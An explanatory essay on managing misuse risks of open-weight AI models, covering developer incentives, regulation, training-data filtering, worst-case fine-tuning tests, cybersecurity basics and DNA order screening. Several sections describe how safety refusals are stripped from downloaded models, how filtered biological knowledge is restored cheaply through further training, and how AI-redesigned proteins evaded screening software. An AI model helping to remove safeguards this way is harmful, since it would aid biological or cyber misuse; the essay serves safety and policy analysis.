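Defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as patching software quickly and screening DNA orders, are probably the most dependable protection against a careless developer. Laws and agreements do little to constrain many of the companies that publish open-weight models. Researchers can make it harder to restore dangerous knowledge to these models, but they have not found a way to keep it out permanently.

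### The least careful developer

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any one of several parties can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on its own judgement, it will happen too often, even if they all mean well. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the risk is too great, but the twentieth disagrees and releases them, which affects everyone.

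Publishing the weights of a dangerous model works the same way. If each of N developers has a probability p of doing so, and they decide independently, then:

Chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten developers and a 10% chance for each, the result is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The table shows how this probability changes when some or all developers become more careful.

| Ten developers | Chance that at least one publishes |
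|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance | 65% |
| Each has a 5% chance | 40% |
| Five never publish, five have a 10% chance | 41% |
| Nine have a 1% chance, one has a 50% chance | 54% |
| Nine have a 1% chance, one has a 10% chance | 18% |

In the fourth row, persuading the nine careful developers never to publish would lower the total only from 54% to 50%. Persuading the careless one to be as careful as an average developer in the first row would lower it to 18%.

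Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same research and may make the same mistakes, and if all ten always made the same choice, the chance of a release would be 10% instead of 65%. But one release can also encourage the next, because a second developer can argue that its model adds little risk. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that everyone is acting for the common good, whereas AI companies must also consider their investors and competitors.

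"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity". People who could each act alone should first compare their evidence, and anyone who is still the only one in favour should suspect that they have made a mistake. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, they should go ahead on any favourable evidence, but if four people can, each should wait for evidence one standard deviation better than neutral. This advice is useful to a conscientious developer but does nothing to restrain one that doesn't care.

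If every developer could veto every release, the curse would work in reverse, and the most pessimistic developer would block models that would have done more good than harm.

### Laws and agreements

Several laws and agreements try to make more developers careful. They differ in whom they bind and in whether anyone can enforce them.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Open-weight models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
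| Information sharing in the Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Little help, since nobody sees who runs a downloaded model | None by law |
| EU AI Act | Any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | Covered, and the most capable get no exemption from the extra duties | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
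| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Covered if the developer signs | None directly, but signing is one way to show compliance with the Act |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Covered | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Some signatories publish them, but no Chinese developer signed | None by law |
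| US–China dialogue | The two governments | No specific commitment announced | None |

The members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses. This could make it harder for a banned user to move from one closed model to another, depending on what the other companies do with the warning. Anthropic's alerts about the unauthorised biology platform didn't keep its operator away for long. Tse and colleagues suggest that information about patterns of abuse on closed services can also indicate how people are probably misusing models that nobody can monitor.

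The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists hacking, chemical weapons and biological weapons among the risks signatories must always assess. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can order a company to withdraw a model, but this does little once people have downloaded it. The Commission's guidelines also generally treat someone who alters a model as its new developer only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Someone who spends $1,200 removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 would use far less computing power than that.

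SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. It mostly holds companies to their own plans and sets no minimum level of safety. It covers biological misuse better than hacking. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the law counts cyberattacks mainly when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. Few of the attacks developers have reported so far would qualify, since people directed many of them and none is known to have done damage on that scale.

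At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment at the White House. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, it centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls and leaves the United States with a self-regulatory system. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Good auditors could catch a company neglecting its own safeguards, but these six companies were already under more scrutiny than most.

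The accord's largest gap is China, whose developers have embraced open-weight models. Researchers say this is helping the country catch up with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Only Beijing can readily bind those developers, which is the best reason to take the US–China dialogue seriously. Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could help stop a crisis from escalating, but it doesn't restrict which models developers can publish. A promise to restrict releases would be easier to check than the ban on biological weapons, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model.

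### What openness is good for

Governments could try to ban powerful open-weight models, but people would then lose the benefits of those models. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. AISI points out that the supplier of an open model can't change it or take it away from people who rely on it, and that some safety research, including AISI's own, needs access to the weights. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about an open model far more thoroughly than claims about a closed one. People can also adapt open models to languages and professions that large companies neglect.

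There is also a political argument for open models. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) warns that without strong open models, a few companies could end up with most of the expertise in training AI, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it. The company publishes open models, as does Z.AI, which helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, so both have an interest in this argument. It is still a good one, particularly for countries whose residents can't access Claude or ChatGPT.

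Most of these benefits don't depend on a model's most dangerous knowledge. A model that knows little about dangerous viruses can still translate a contract or summarise a patient's notes. It is harder to leave out hacking ability without also hurting defenders. Tse and colleagues also think that models well below the frontier need only light checks, which would spare most open releases.

### Leaving dangerous biology out

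Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Users have to teach the model the missing material rather than just switch off its refusals.

In the best-known test, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents that seemed relevant to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training, many of them harmless. A more selective filter that used a classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

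The filtered models did badly on questions about the missing subject but performed as well as before on everything else the team measured. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the model) of further training on the missing material, more than ten times as many as the other safeguards did. But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a document.

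These models were tiny by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. Two follow-ups in 2026 suggest that filtering has more effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering out medical content by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents only lowered performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power.

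The second follow-up, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested the method on biological design models, whose developers already use it. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how such proteins behave and barely affected their other abilities. But one family of viruses accounted for more than three-quarters of the loss in one of the main tests of the largest model, so the filter may do little to limit predictions about many other families. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 of computing.

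Maiwald and colleagues also calculate that someone could reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 if they already had suitable training material. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless research material they used had cost over $200,000 to create, and a dangerous collection would take rarer expertise. The price of computing would stop nobody. The lack of good material might stop an amateur, but a state laboratory probably has that material already.

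Filtering training data can fail even when nobody tampers with the model. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biological data when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, and the model did about as well in biology as a similar one trained without the cut. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn much from the half that remains. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that the results depend on how developers filter, and complain that companies rarely disclose enough to allow comparisons. They also ask whether a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from harmless material, which would matter more as models improve.

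### Testing for the worst case

Before publishing a model, a developer can also find out what an attacker could modify it to do. Ordinary safety tests of an open model can be misleading because they measure refusals that users can remove.

In 2025, OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks of its open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

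The altered model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, it was slightly ahead of the best open models on some tests and level with them on others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model hadn't reached "High" in either field. OpenAI then published the original model.

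OpenAI was judging its own product, but it gave the extra training to gpt-oss and not to the rival open models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add to the existing risk. The larger problem is that a test like this can go out of date, because attackers may find better ways to train a model a year after its release.

Some other developers have accepted the idea of worst-case testing. Before releasing its open model Inkling in 2026, Thinking Machines Lab ran a worst-case study and had four outside organisations test the model. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company also said that a model behind the frontier is not necessarily safe to release, because a model that is easier to adapt could be easier to misuse. Tse and colleagues call worst-case tests a necessary step for open releases and recommend suspending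 a release if the model crosses certain limits.

A test reduces misuse only if a bad result would change the developer's decision, and a careless developer may not run one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to judge how well any technical safeguard for open models works against real attackers. For now, these tests are more useful for reassuring people about weak models than for making strong models safe to publish.

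### Security that works against any model

An attacker who can't get into a network gains nothing by switching to another AI model, so the NCSC's advice on basic security still applies to nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. AI mainly makes neglected security more dangerous. According to Martin, the agency warned that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes.

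The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme covers most of the basics: firewalls, safe settings, prompt updates, access control, and protection against malware. The government says that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. Part of that difference must come from careful organisations being more likely to join, but the controls could have a much smaller effect and still be worth the cost.

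Many organisations still don't follow this advice. One remedy is to make software companies responsible for more of the work. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to sell them without known exploitable flaws and to provide security updates. A small clinic is more likely to be safe if its equipment arrives secure and updates itself than if the clinic has to hire an expert to secure it.

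AI can do some of the repair work. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Today's models are much stronger, and the owners of old but important software could use them in the same way. The owners would still have to check the repairs and get users to install them.

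Basic security still displaces some attacks, because a criminal who fails to break into one company can try the next. A spy who wants a particular ministry's email has less choice of target and will keep trying. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. So basic security can prevent most current attacks and still not be enough against the strongest future ones.

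### DNA orders and disease surveillance

Some of the materials needed for a biological weapon come from companies that can refuse to supply them. Many laboratories, for example, order DNA from specialised manufacturers. A careful manufacturer compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. These checks work whether the customer got advice from Claude, an open model or a textbook.

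Screening of synthetic DNA orders has been largely voluntary. Companies with roughly 80% of the world's commercial DNA synthesis capacity belong to a consortium that has promised to screen orders. The United States adopted rules in 2024 that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, as part of a biotechnology law that then needed approval from the European Parliament and member states.

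A voluntary system for DNA manufacturers has the same weakness as voluntary restraint by AI developers, since one careless supplier can undo the work of many careful ones. But closing or regulating a careless DNA manufacturer reduces the supply, because it has to make and ship a physical product for every order, and its stock cannot be downloaded and shared.

AI could also make screening less effective. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the improved software caught on average about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to still work. The researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been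 dangerous. The study shows that screening software needs regular updates and that its makers can respond quickly when researchers warn them before publishing.

Screening can't stop someone who obtains an agent without ordering DNA, or a state that makes its own DNA. Disease surveillance covers some of these cases, because doctors and laboratories can detect an outbreak whatever caused it. Public health agencies already look for new infections in hospitals, in sewage and among air travellers. If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak three weeks earlier means finding it seven doublings earlier, when there are 1/128 as many infections. Early detection only helps if a government is ready to act, with tests, protective equipment and a way to produce vaccines quickly. Surveillance is much less useful against toxins, which don't spread from person to person.

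### Which measures work against whom

Nobody has tested these measures against one another, so the ratings below are rough judgements. They leave out the use of biological weapons by criminal gangs, who have little reason to seek them.

| Measure | Field | State programmes | Criminal gangs | Individuals and small groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and agreements on developers | Both | Little effect | Some, if they delay strong open models | Some, for the same reason |
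| Filtering training data | Biology | Little effect | – | Useful if they lack the missing material |
| Worst-case tests before release | Both | Little effect | Some, if the developer acts on the result | Some, for the same reason |
| Basic security and fast repair | Cyber | Makes attacks slower and costlier | Large effect | Large effect |
| DNA screening | Biology | Little effect | – | Large effect on anyone who has to order DNA |
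| Disease surveillance | Biology | Limits the harm | – | Limits the harm |

For cyberattacks, the case for putting defence first is strong. Defensive methods already exist, they also work against attackers who don't use AI, and potential victims can adopt them without anyone else's agreement. Laws on developers add less, because criminals can already download open models that are good enough for most current attacks.

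Preventing biological misuse depends more on what developers do. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus within hours, as a hospital can update its software, so keeping amateurs from getting good advice matters more. Filtering and screening support each other, since someone who gets past one still faces the other. Both are weakest against a trained scientist in a state laboratory that has its own data and DNA. Against that threat, governments still have to rely mainly on intelligence, deterrence and preparing for an outbreak.
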